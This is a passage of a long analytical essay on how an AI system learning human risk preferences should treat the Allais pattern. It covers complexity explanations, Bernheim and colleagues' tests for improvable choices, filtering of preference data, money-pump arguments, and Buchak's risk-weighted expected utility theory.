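Part of this dispute is about the word "preferences". Oprea uses it only for rankings that ought to count when someone judges a person's welfare, while most economists use it for whatever people reliably choose. In Oprea's sense, probability weights are not preferences, so a system may use them to predict its user's choices but should leave them out when it acts for the user. Wakker agrees with that advice and has worked on removing the weights from people's choices to recover their tastes. But the mirrors show only that something like probability weighting can be a mistake. Someone who followed Buchak's theory would value every mirror correctly and still care about certainty in a real gamble.

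### Four ways complexity could produce the pattern

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber have studied cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether their own answer is the best one. People with more of it tend to give answers closer to the middle of the range. Suppose a person moves every probability except 100% one-fifth of the way towards 50%. An 80% chance then feels like 74%, 25% like 30% and 20% like 26%. A sure sum stays at 100% because there is nothing to work out. The next table shows the earlier choice between 16 and 21 francs for two people who do this.

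| True utility of 16 francs | Correct choices | First problem, safe and risky | Second problem, safe and risky | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Safe in both | 0.85 and 0.74 | 0.255 and 0.260 | Second choice |
| 0.78 | Risky in both | 0.78 and 0.74 | 0.234 and 0.260 | First choice |

Both people show the Allais pattern, and each makes one mistake, but in different problems. Even with a complete model of this bias, a learner would need the utility of 16 francs to identify which choice to correct. The bias is also systematic, so repeating the question would not remove it.

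A second approach predicts errors from the features of the problem, using complexity indices that economists have built. To calculate one important component, they line up the payoffs of two options ticket by ticket, from worst to best. They then take the average absolute difference between the paired payoffs and subtract the absolute difference between the options' average payoffs. For 16 francs against an 80% chance of 21, the result is 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4. After dividing the chances by four, it is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.

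By this measure the second problem is simpler, since both options usually pay nothing. The difference in average payoff has also fallen by a factor of four, from 0.80 to 0.20. If errors depend on that difference relative to complexity, people should do equally well in both problems, and noise would not favour the Allais pattern. But people do not seem to do equally well in the Zurich data, where the response-time condition revealed a preference in 93% of the choices that included a sure sum and 86% of the scaled-down ones. To explain the common ratio effect, a complexity index should probably give a lower score to options with a certain payoff, which people find easy to evaluate.

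Complexity indices are still useful to an AI system learning human preferences because it can use them to identify in advance which answers deserve less weight. They can also help it avoid mistaking errors for a dislike of risk, which may happen when a gamble is hard to evaluate and the alternative is not.

People may also count complexity against a gamble. In a model by the economist Indira Puri, a person subtracts a penalty from a gamble's expected utility, and the penalty grows with the number of possible outcomes. Suppose that 16 francs has a utility of 0.78 and that the penalty is 0.04 larger for two possible outcomes than for one. In the first problem, the sure sum is worth 0.78 and the gamble 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, so the person takes the sure sum. In the second problem, both options have two outcomes and therefore the same penalty, so the person prefers the 20% chance of 21 francs, which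 has an expected utility of 0.200, against 0.195 for the other option. The same reasoning applies to Allais's original problem, in which option A has one outcome, B has three, and C and D have two each.

Data from McGranaghan and colleagues (2026) count against this explanation. In one set of problems, participants on average considered $15 for certain to be as good as a 50% chance of $38. They also considered a gamble with an 80% chance of $15, a 10% chance of a larger prize and a 10% chance of nothing. Expected utility implies that the larger prize would again have to be $38 to match the sure $15, and a penalty for the third outcome would push it higher. But $29 was enough, so people seemed to like the more complicated gamble. The result held for most of the probabilities in the study. Some people may still prefer simpler gambles, but a designer shouldn't assume that users in general do.

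The fourth mechanism is caution. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025) found that people undervalue options they find complex, even after allowing for risk aversion and mistaken beliefs. Participants' tasks ranged from updating beliefs to judging what they saw on a screen. The effect was larger for people who were both more averse to ambiguity, in Ellsberg's sense, and less sure of their own answers. The researchers suggest that people who can't work out what an option is worth treat its value as ambiguous. For example, someone who thinks a gamble is worth between $14 and $18 to them may treat it as worth little more than $14, and take a sure $15 instead. The study did not include Allais's problems, but a sure sum would have the same advantage there, because people know what it is worth.

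### When an AI can do the calculation

A learner should average out random errors, but in close choices this takes a lot of data. The expected utility maximiser in the first example takes the safer option 56% of the time in the second problem. To have a 95% chance that the majority answer is right, the system would have to ask about 170 times. It could ask fewer times by also using the answers to the first problem, where the preference is clearer. But this assumes that the person wants the same thing in both problems, which the Allais pattern puts in doubt. In practice the system can often leave such a choice unresolved, because the options are so close in value that the user loses little either way.

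Mistakes and effort that come from difficult calculation are different, because an AI system can do the calculation. For example, the person who values 16 francs at 0.78 loses 0.04 when there are two outcomes to think about. If the 0.04 is the effort of evaluating the gamble, it disappears once the system has done the work. The gamble is then worth 0.80, and the system should choose it in both problems. A system that copied the user's original choices would keep avoiding effort that is no longer needed. The user should also become less cautious if the system can narrow the range of what the gamble might be worth to them and they trust the result.

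However, the calculation requires more than the average payoff. Oprea points out that telling people the average completely solves the problem for a mirror, but the value of a gamble also depends on the person's attitude to risk. The system has to learn that attitude from the user's choices, which complexity may also have distorted. It would do better to start with choices the user finds easy, and to show its working on the hard ones so that the user can object.

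Some of the penalty may be unrelated to effort. Suppose a user must choose between an insurance policy that pays a fixed sum for any accident and a cheaper one with twelve different payouts. The system can read the conditions, calculate that the second policy is the better deal and offer to handle any claims. A user who preferred the first policy only to avoid paperwork should then switch. Another might still want the first policy because they can plan around a single figure or would like to understand their cover without asking a machine. The system should treat that simplicity as something the user values and buy the first policy, despite its higher premium.

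## Which tests can identify choices that a person would want improved?

No available test reliably identifies choices that a person would want improved. Checking whether the person understood the options works best, but it misses many errors. Two broader tests, one based on confidence and one on similar problems without risk, lead to opposite conclusions about the common ratio effect. An AI system that used any of the three tests to filter its data could discard preferences that people really hold.

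Most of the evidence comes from Bernheim and colleagues, whose experiments covered more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They point out that an improvable choice isn't always a mistake. Someone who picks an insurance policy by a rule of thumb may be right to save the effort, even if an adviser with more time could find a better policy.

### Misunderstanding, poor search and different aims

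A person may misunderstand the options or their consequences, understand them but fail to find the one that best serves their aims, or have aims that somebody else thinks are wrong. Bernheim and colleagues argue that evidence can reveal misunderstandings and sometimes failures to find the best option, but can hardly show that someone's aims are wrong.

They give the example of people who seem to consume too many sugary drinks. A researcher could show that these people have false beliefs about the health risks, or that they care about their health but don't think about it when they buy a drink. Either finding would reveal a misunderstanding. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the researcher has no further facts to cite. The same is true of a user who can state every probability and prize in Allais's first problem and still wants the certain million.

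Poor search is hard to observe. Bernheim and colleagues imagine someone who dislikes risk but finds it tiring to work out how much, and so picks the gamble that pays more on average. These choices would satisfy every expected utility axiom, but the person could still choose better by their own standards.

### The choices that count as evidence

Economists use the term "welfare-relevant domain" for the choices that an analyst accepts as evidence of what is good for a person. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) describes a two-step method in which the analyst decides which choices deserve deference, then judges the person's welfare from those choices alone. An analyst can justify removing a choice from the domain by showing that it fails a test for improvable choices. A choice that passes may still be unsound, because the person may have made a kind of error that the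 test doesn't detect.

Bernheim and Taubinsky require two pieces of evidence before calling a choice an error. The person must choose differently when the same options appear in another form or on another menu, and must misunderstand the options in only one of the two situations. This test avoids the circularity of defining errors as choices that conflict with true preferences, since an analyst needs error-free choices to find those preferences. Suppose a user picks A over B when a system states plain probabilities, but B over A when it presents the same gambles in three steps. If the user misread only the plain version, the learner should discard the choice of A. If the user understood both versions, the learner should keep both choices as evidence of the user's preferences.

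The learner then needs a way to handle choices that conflict. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule therefore doesn't rank gambles A and B for the user who wavers between them. In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, a man would sell his football tickets for between $50 and $60, depending on how the question is put. The analyst concludes only that the tickets are worth $50 to $60 to him.

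By this standard, the Allais pattern contains no conflict. A, B, C and D are four different gambles, so a person can rank A above B and D above C without contradiction. The pattern is inconsistent only if the analyst also requires independence. A system that applied this standard would choose A and D for the user, but it would have no guidance on gambles the user had never faced. To generalise, it would need a formula such as expected utility or the rank-dependent model, and that formula would need a separate justification.

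### Did the person understand the options?

In the main experiment by Bernheim and colleagues, 999 people each made 20 choices. A typical risky problem offered $25 for certain or an 80% chance of $30, shown as bags of coloured tickets. The scaled-down version divided both chances by five, offering a 20% chance of $25 or a 16% chance of $30. Before each choice, two-thirds of the participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the amount it paid. The researchers treated a wrong entry as a sign that the choice might be improvable.

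Participants got 11% of these tables wrong. When their tables were right, they took the sure sum 75% of the time and chose the safe option 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down problems. When their tables were wrong, they took the sure sum 67% of the time, and the drop was 8 points. The common ratio effect was therefore stronger among choices that people had understood, so this kind of misunderstanding doesn't explain it.

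However, noise might explain much of it. Over all the gambles, safe choices fell from 74% to 59%. If a Boltzmann-rational group takes the sure sum 74% of the time, dividing the utility gap by five lowers that share to about 55%. The experiment therefore can't show how many participants had a genuine Allais preference, and Bernheim and colleagues did not set out to measure this.

The researchers used riskless problems to find out how many errors the test misses. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants might have to calculate it. For example, participants chose between $25 and 0.8 × $30, which is $24, so $25 was the right answer.

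| Riskless choices | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Table filled in correctly | 74.5% | 2.7% |
| Table filled in wrongly | 14.9% | 7.9% |

When the table was wrong, about 35% of choices were also wrong, compared with 3% otherwise. But the test missed a quarter of the wrong choices and flagged 17% of the right ones. Bernheim and colleagues are not very worried about these false alarms, because a person who misread the options was right only by luck. That is a good reason to discard a flagged choice but not to reverse it, since reversing every flagged choice would have corrected 7.9% of all choices and made another 14.9% wrong.

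The test probably misses more when there is real risk. In 1,614 cases, the same person faced two versions of a risky problem that differed only in the size of the safer prize. In 6% of these cases, the person chose the gamble when the safer prize was larger but rejected it when the safer prize was smaller. The tables gave no warning in three-quarters of these reversals. Asking for more information, such as each gamble's average payout, would catch some further errors but would also flag people who don't care about averages.

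### How confident was the person?

Asking people how sure they are of a choice could catch errors that no questionnaire anticipates, as long as they sense that something is wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. Bernheim and colleagues analysed the one-third of participants who filled in the tables only after making all their choices, so that the tables couldn't affect the ratings.

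Ratings below 50 flagged 11% of risky choices. When a sure sum was available, people had taken it in only 43% of flagged choices, compared with 78% of the rest. The common ratio effect was reversed among flagged choices, with safe choices 15 percentage points more common in the problems with scaled-down probabilities, whereas they were 19 points less common among the rest. This test therefore implies that the people who need help are those who lack the Allais pattern.

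In a follow-up, 600 people rated eight possible reasons for their doubts. For 22% of the risky choices, the highest-rated reason was one that suggests the choice could be improved, such as a worry about having used a bad shortcut. For 87%, it was one that doesn't, such as a near tie between the options. Some choices count in both groups because reasons of both kinds shared the highest rating. The most common reason, rated highest for half of the choices, was that people couldn't know what they would get. Any gamble brings this kind of doubt, which may explain why people who took the sure sum felt more confident.

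Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, object to this reading of the answers. They repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason what they had meant. When it was the top reason, participants answered 74% of the time that not knowing the payoff made them unsure which option they preferred. Most participants therefore seem to have understood the confidence question to be about their decision. Enke and Graeber add that their field never proposed confidence as a general way to detect mistakes, but concede that some of their own earlier work was imprecise about this.

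Their reply defends the question, but it doesn't justify deleting unsure answers from a learner's data. Someone who is uncertain how much they dislike risk may be choosing as well as anyone could with the same information. Enke and Graeber suggest treating many apparent anomalies as the result of imperfect information rather than as mistakes or unusual tastes. Deleting the unsure answers would also bias the remaining data. In the main experiment, it would raise the share of choices for the sure sum from 76% to 78% and the common ratio effect from 17 to 19 points. These shifts are small because the test flagged few choices, but more data would not remove them.

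### Does the same pattern appear without risk?

Pattern matching generalises the reasoning behind Oprea's mirrors. If a pattern in people's choices between gambles also appears as a systematic error in riskless problems, the researcher infers that it is an error in the gambles too.

At first the results seemed to support this inference. Participants who filled in the tables afterwards got 24% of the riskless problems wrong, and their errors looked like risk aversion and a common ratio effect. Pattern matching therefore implies that the common ratio effect is improvable, whereas the confidence test implies this of its absence.

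A simpler explanation is that some participants mistook a riskless bag for a gamble. In the tables, they wrote that different tickets in the bag paid different amounts. The next table shows the results when the researchers separated these cases or tried to prevent the confusion. The common ratio effect is the fall in the share of safe choices, in percentage points.

| Group | Real gambles: sure sum | Real gambles: common ratio effect | Riskless: "sure" option | Riskless: "common ratio effect" |
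|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 17 | 64% | 14 |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 15 | 55% | 6 |
| Riskless problem mistaken for a gamble | – | – | 71% | 23 |
| Riskless problem recognised | – | – | 53% | 4 |
| Oprea's format, no errors in training | 81% | 16 | 49% | 0 |

A person who always chose the larger amount would score 50% and 0 in the riskless columns. After the researchers excluded confused participants, behaviour in the riskless problems came close to those scores, but the pattern in real gambles stayed as strong as before.

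Oprea answered similar criticism of his own study by suggesting that people who fail training questions are inattentive and take the same shortcuts everywhere. If so, people who pass the questions should show less of the pattern in real gambles too. In the new experiment that used his format, they showed more of it, with a common ratio effect of 16 points compared with 10 for the others. Correcting people's training errors did not always work. In the main experiment, participants who had made and corrected an error about a riskless bag later mistook 27% of riskless problems for gambles, compared with 5% for everyone else.

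The small pattern that remained may come from people doubting their own arithmetic. In another experiment, when the second option paid more, people chose it 93% of the time if only the first option needed a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did. They treated their own answer as uncertain and avoided that option more often. This costs them money in a riskless problem, but it doesn't show that caution about a real gamble is a mistake.

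These findings remove an argument for correcting the common ratio effect, but they don't prove that people would endorse the effect on reflection. Someone might misjudge probabilities only when real risk is involved, and a riskless problem would not expose that error.

### Turning the tests into data filters

A system that learns preferences can use each test as a rule for discarding answers or giving them less weight. Developers of language models already use such rules on human ratings. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree and less to controversial ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes excluding raters whose answers are too inconsistent, but cautions that this may discard valid information along with noise.

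Whether disagreement between raters is noise depends on the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experiences, which developers should keep. Differences in attitudes to risk are mostly of the second kind. The model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) removes careless answers but keeps systematic differences between groups of raters. It could preserve Allais preferences if they were more common in some recorded groups than in others, but probably not if they were spread evenly across the population.

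Filtering is also risky when a system learns from a single user. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, about half of the participants conveyed their risk preferences to an AI agent better through past choices than through written instructions, while a quarter did better with written instructions. For many users, a filter would therefore delete the best evidence the system has.

The three tests would distort the data in different ways. A check on understanding removes answers from people who misread the options, whatever they chose. A confidence filter mostly removes choices to gamble, which makes users look more cautious than they are. Pattern matching classifies a whole type of behaviour as mistaken, so a learner that relied on it would remove the probability weights from every user's model. If that classification were wrong, the learner would erase every genuine Allais preference. Combining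 pattern matching with the confidence filter would be worse still, because pattern matching rejects the common ratio effect and the filter rejects its absence.

### What a false alarm costs

Bernheim and colleagues consider false alarms more harmful than misses. When an analyst uses several tests, one may catch an error that another missed, but further tests can't restore a sound choice that the analyst has already discarded. They also argue that anyone who overrules a free choice should meet a high standard of proof. If an AI system misses an error, the user still gets what they chose, but a false alarm can make the system act against the user's wishes in many later decisions. A false alarm isn't always worse, though, because a missed error in a pension plan could cost more than an unwanted correction to a small bet.

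Suppose a user shows the Allais pattern, and a learner tests both answers and discards the pattern if the test flags either one. The test misses 25% of improvable choices and wrongly flags 17% of sound ones, the rates from the riskless problems. If the two flags are independent, the learner keeps the pattern of a user with a genuine preference with probability 0.83 × 0.83, or 69%. It keeps the pattern of a user with one improvable answer with probability 0.25 × 0.83, or 21%.

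| Genuine patterns among the 1,000 | Genuine patterns deleted | Improvable patterns deleted | Improvable patterns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78 | 594 | 156 |
| 500 | 156 | 396 | 104 |
| 750 | 233 | 198 | 52 |

The filter deletes 31% of genuine preferences in every row, and in the last row most of what it deletes is genuine. The true loss may be smaller, because the same people tend to make many of the errors. Half of the participants who filled in tables before choosing got all their risky tables right. With real gambles, the test would probably flag fewer sound choices but also miss more errors.

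Suppose that overriding a genuine preference does three times as much harm as leaving an error alone. The system should then override a flagged answer only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be improvable. If that probability was 50% before the flag, the flag raises it to 82%, which is enough. If it was 25%, the flag raises it to only 60%, and the system should leave the answer alone or ask the user.

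The learner doesn't know what share of answers could be improved, and Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective way to estimate the probability that a particular choice is an error. Giving doubtful answers less weight doesn't avoid the problem, because setting the weights requires such an estimate. Treating unusual answers as the likely errors can lead the learner to discount the best evidence of what people want. If people usually see their options in a confusing form, the few answers they give when the options are clear will look like outliers.

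A system can avoid some of this by helping the user before the choice. When participants filled in the tables first, their errors in riskless problems fell from 24% to 11%, while their choices between real gambles hardly changed. A financial assistant could ask a user to confirm what each option pays and how likely each result is, and correct any factual mistakes before the user decides. Filling in the tables correctly for the risky problems took about 45 seconds on average, so this check would make sense for choosing a pension but not for every small purchase.

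## Should the axioms be the standard for a person's values?

The arguments for the expected utility axioms give an AI system good reason to show users a conflict in their choices, but not to resolve it for them. Tests for improvable choices can't determine whether a system should correct a user, because they are designed to detect misreading and miscalculation. Someone may make neither mistake and still choose A and D in the Allais problems. Whether a system should correct that person depends on whether people who understand the axioms and decline to follow them are still obliged to do so.

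### The two-penny argument

The best-known argument for correction is the money pump, in which a person's preferences lead them to pay for changes that leave them where they started. *The Allais Paradox* (2008), a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a simple example. People choose first between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, then between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. The second pair is the first with both chances multiplied by 0.34. Suppose a player prefers the sure $24,000 in the first pair and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second, and would pay a penny to act on either preference. The player enters a game with a 34% chance of reaching a a final stage, where a switch determines the prize. Setting A gives $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts at A. Before the game begins, the player faces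 the second pair of options and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the player reaches the final stage, the options become the first pair, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

1. Before noon, leaving the switch at A gives a 34% chance of $24,000, while moving it to B gives a 33% chance of $27,000. The player pays a penny to move it to B.
2. At noon, the host rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player wins nothing.
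3. If it shows 34 or less, A now pays $24,000 for certain, while B pays $27,000 unless a 34-sided die shows 34. The player pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

The switch is back where it started and the player is two cents poorer. If the game ended at noon, the player has lost one cent on a setting that made no difference. Whatever the dice show, someone who never touched the switch does better, by 1.34 cents on average. The loss is small only because the host charges a penny per move. If the host charged $100, a player willing to pay it would lose $100 or $200.

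Yudkowsky grants that certainty feels reassuring, but he takes the feeling as evidence of how human minds work, not as evidence that the sure option is wiser.

### Ways to avoid the loss

The player could make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. They would move the switch to B before noon and leave it there, paying one penny for the gamble they preferred. But after a low roll, the player would rather have the certain $24,000, and sticking to the plan means choosing against that preference. If making the plan has changed the preference, the player avoids the money pump but no longer has the preferences that this reply was meant to defend. An AI system could help by locking the switch, but it would then be refusing a user's clear request for a certain $24,000 because of what the same user wanted that morning.

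A player could also look ahead and leave the switch at A. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that there is no point in paying to move the switch to B if you know you will pay to move it back. The player then loses no money, but ends up with the 34% chance of $24,000, the gamble they liked less.

A player who looks ahead can also lose money in a different game. Suppose the switch starts at B and, before noon, the host offers to lock it there for a penny. The player predicts that they would move an unlocked switch to A after a low roll, so declining the lock would leave them with a 34% chance of $24,000. They prefer a 33% chance of $27,000, even after paying a penny, so they buy the lock. Someone who simply left the switch at B would have had the same gamble and kept the penny. This looks less foolish than the two-penny loss, since people do pay for protection against their own later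 choices, for example by putting savings where they can't easily withdraw them. Still, the player needs the protection only because their preferences follow the Allais pattern.

The remaining reply counts regret as part of the outcome, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $24,000 is worse than winning nothing at noon. Another commenter would happily pay both pennies, as one pays for insurance. Insurance explains the second penny, which buys certainty, but not the first. A player who dreads regret and knows that the switch can still be changed after noon should leave it at A from the start, so a consistent regret-avoider doesn't lose money to this pump. But as with the redescribed outcomes discussed earlier, a learner that adds feelings to the outcomes whenever choices conflict will never find a conflict.

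Similar arguments apply to Ellsberg's problems. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) constructs a pump that needs fewer assumptions than earlier ones. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person prefers a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads to one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and likewise prefers a ticket on tails to one on black. Someone then offers to tell the person whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

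- If they match, the heads ticket and the red ticket win or lose together, so the person has no reason to prefer either.
- If they don't match, the heads ticket wins exactly when the black ticket would, and the red ticket wins exactly when the tails ticket would. If the person now likes the red ticket at least as much as the heads ticket, their preference for heads over red has gone. If they still like heads better, they must also like black better than tails, so their preference for tails over black has gone.

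Either way, at least one of the original preferences disappears whatever the announcement is. Suppose the preference for heads over red disappears. A dealer plans to make the announcement and then offer the holder of a heads ticket one cent to swap it for a red one. The holder foresees accepting but doesn't want to end up with the red ticket, so they pay a cent now to cancel both the announcement and the offer. They could have kept the cent by hearing the announcement and refusing the swap.

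The proof assumes that the person can rank any two options, that the rankings are transitive, and that possibilities ruled out by the evidence stop mattering. It covers people who look ahead and people who don't, but not people who stick to plans. Elga and Gustafsson also say that anyone who infers irrationality from such losses has to answer many existing objections. Some economists reject the inference outright. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, think that Savage was wise not to base his axioms on money-pump arguments, and they cite a 2001 paper by Robin Cubitt and Sugden that argues against their validity in general.

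Even if the money-pump arguments succeed, they don't show a learner which of two conflicting choices to change, and neither do the axioms. A system acting for a user can also prevent the loss without changing the user's preferences. Before paying for a trade, it can check whether the series of trades would leave the user with something they could have kept for less. That check would have saved both pennies. A learner that instead changed the user's attitude to risk would alter thousands of ordinary decisions in which nobody was using a money pump against the user.

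### Respecting attitudes to risk

Allais thought the choices needed no correction. According to Mongin, Allais was less interested in whether a pair of choices is rational than in whether the person making them is. He hinted at an "experimental definition of rationality", in which researchers would use a separate test to identify rational people and then observe how they choose. A few of his followers tried this in the 1970s, collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Mongin would like decision theorists to revive this approach and give special weight to the rules that the most reflective participants endorse. The test of rationality must not include accepting the independence axiom, or the experiment would assume its own result. Even if most careful people endorse the Allais pattern, a particular user might think it a blunder, which is a further problem for a preference learner.

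Lara Buchak has the most developed theory on which the pattern can be rational. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that utilities and probabilities don't settle how a person should choose, because the person must also decide how much weight to give to gains that only some possible futures would bring. A risk function r records that weight. To value a gamble, start with the utility of its worst outcome. Then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

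REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, and P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better.

In Buchak's example, a man can keep a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. If he joins, he is sure of at least 1, with an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of gaining another 2 and a 1% chance of gaining another 1.

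| Risk function | Start-up | Stable job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p², cautious | 3.10 | 4 | Stable job |
| r(p) = p, expected utility | 4.01 | 4 | Start-up |
| r(p) = √p, bold | 4.88 | 4 | Start-up |

For the Allais problems, Buchak gives nothing a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. With r(p) = p²,

A = 1

B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

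D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

so the person takes A and D. With the same utilities, ordinary expected utility would favour B, at 1.09, and D.

Buchak's arithmetic is the same as in the rank-dependent models already described, but she interprets r differently. Psychologists usually treat the weights as a description of how people distort probabilities. Buchak treats them as part of how a person pursues their aims, so a system that removed them would no longer be following that person's preferences. She argues that people who weight probabilities this way have consistent values and reason consistently about how to pursue them, and she denies that they expose themselves to sure losses. She also proved that if someone's preferences obey a set of axioms weaker than those for expected utility, the preferences determine the probabilities, the risk function and the utilities, apart from the utilities' zero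 point and unit. This suggests that a system could learn all three from a person's choices, although it would need far more choices than the Allais problems supply.

Whether a person switches also depends on the shape of r. Squaring keeps equal ratios equal, so a person with r(p) = p² has the same threshold in both of Yudkowsky's problems. They take the sure $24,000 in the first only if its utility is at least 94.2% of that of $27,000, and the same figure applies in the second, so they never switch and never enter the pump. No other power of p produces the switch either. A function such as r(p) = p/(2 − p) does, because the thresholds become 94.3% and 96.5%, and someone for whom $24,000 has 95% of the utility of $27,000 falls between them and switches. A designer who adopted Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², her usual example of a risk function, would therefore respect the pattern in Allais's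 original problem but be unable to represent the common ratio effect.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that a person who takes the sure million still faces uncertainty from illness, lawsuits and luck. Expected utility gives the same answer whether one lists all these possibilities or averages them first, but Buchak's formula can give different answers. With r(p) = p², a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9, but if one first merges the two lower outcomes at their risk-weighted value of 1/4, it is worth 4/9. Buchak accepts this and says that outcomes should include everything the person cares about.

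Thoma and Weisberg therefore recalculated the Allais problems with the rest of life included. They replaced each prize with a bell curve centered on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This spread is so narrow that the person is more than 99.9999% sure that life without the million will go worse than they would expect it to go with the million.

| Option | Prizes alone | Rest of life included |
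|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.073 |

The person now takes B and D, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. Raising the exponent in r to make the person more cautious didn't restore the Allais pattern, because the person came to prefer C to D before preferring A to B. The pattern returned only with a smaller spread, and then only for some exponents. Even the exponent of 2 is severe, since a person with that risk function who valued money in proportion to its amount would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

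Buchak (2017) answered in *Replies to Commentators*. Thoma and Weisberg themselves consider one defence, that people may choose how far ahead to look when they describe an outcome. If so, a system has to learn how far ahead the user looks as well as the user's risk function. Otherwise, given identical estimates of a user's attitudes, one system could recommend A because it evaluated the prizes, while another recommended B because it evaluated the user's whole future.

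Buchak's theory is enough to show that violating independence doesn't by itself make the Allais pattern a mistake. But a given user who chose A may still have done so by misjudging the odds, not for Buchak's reasons.

### Asking the person

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa would let each person decide whether the axioms are the standard for their values. In a 2010 definition that Dietrich and colleagues discuss, behaviour is rational for someone if they don't want to change it after seeing it analysed. Gilboa hopes that theorists will "preach" the classical axioms, and would count them as successful if people who understood them then wished to change their choices. Choosing D would therefore be irrational for Savage if he prefers C after seeing the analysis, but rational for Allais if he still prefers D.

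Gilboa's definition suits a preference learner well because applying it requires only the user's response, not a theory of the user's true preferences. But people can keep a choice because they didn't understand the analysis, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants probably did when they kept a gamble that paid less. Taken literally, the definition makes it rational for them to accept less money and get nothing in return. It can also make a sound choice count as irrational if someone changes it because an expert seems to expect them to.

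A system can fix part of this problem by testing understanding separately from agreement. It could ask the user what each option pays on ticket 1 and on ticket 50, and which pairs of choices the axiom allows. It could then ask for a reason, as Allais's followers did. A user who answers correctly and says that a guaranteed million is worth more to them than the chance of winning more has met Gilboa's standard, which just clicking "keep my answer" does not do. But the system must not require the reason to be convincing, because that would test agreement again.

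Whether a choice counts as irrational also depends on which argument the user sees. Allais's argument led some of Humphrey and Kruse's participants to stop obeying the sure-thing principle. If that argument counts as analysis, then by Gilboa's definition their original obedience was irrational for them. Gilboa has the classical theory in mind, but nothing in his definition favours Savage's argument over Allais's, so a system that presented only one of them would largely determine whether the user's choice counted as irrational.

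### Is there a consistent person underneath?

Both correction and Gilboa's test are easiest to defend if careful thought would uncover one consistent set of preferences. Many behavioural economists assume this when they give policy advice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", for example, want to help people make the decisions they would have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

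In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden described the imagined maker of those decisions as an inner rational agent, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. They objected that economists assume this agent is consistent without explaining how it would reason. Correcting a person's choices for inattention shows what they would choose if they were attentive, but it would take further evidence to show that those choices obey the axioms.

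Savage is a good test case because he described how he changed his mind. Dietrich and colleagues reconstructed his thinking to see whether it was sound and whether it supports the search for hidden consistent preferences. They started from the philosopher John Broome's doubt that people can reason their way to consistency just by believing that rationality requires it, and they argue that Savage did something better.

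1. Looking at a list of prizes and probabilities, he found that he preferred D to C.
2. He then pictured the options as 100 numbered tickets. Supposing that one of tickets 1 to 11 came up, he preferred the smaller certain prize to a 10-to-1 chance of the larger one. Supposing that any other ticket came up, he didn't care which option he held.
3. From these attitudes he concluded that he preferred C to D.
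4. He now had two opposite preferences, and the older one faded.

In the third step, Savage applied the sure-thing principle directly to his own preferences. He didn't need the premise that rational people obey it, so Broome's objection doesn't apply to his reasoning. But his preference for D went away by itself, not through reasoning, and Savage admitted that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

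The preference for D also wasn't a mistake of the kind that Thaler and Sunstein describe. Savage could see every prize and probability, made no arithmetic errors, and didn't give in to temptation. He preferred D when he looked at a list and C when he looked at tickets, and he settled on C because his own theory describes options the way the tickets do. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that his self-correction was coherent but gives no support to economists who want to correct other people.

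Savage's own comparison shows that a conflict between two preferences doesn't establish which one is mistaken. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and decides that he was about to make an error. Perhaps he was, but he might equally decide that he is too stingy about small purchases and that the larger bill puts the radio in proportion. Savage gives no reason why judging the radio as a separate purchase is the right way to look at it.

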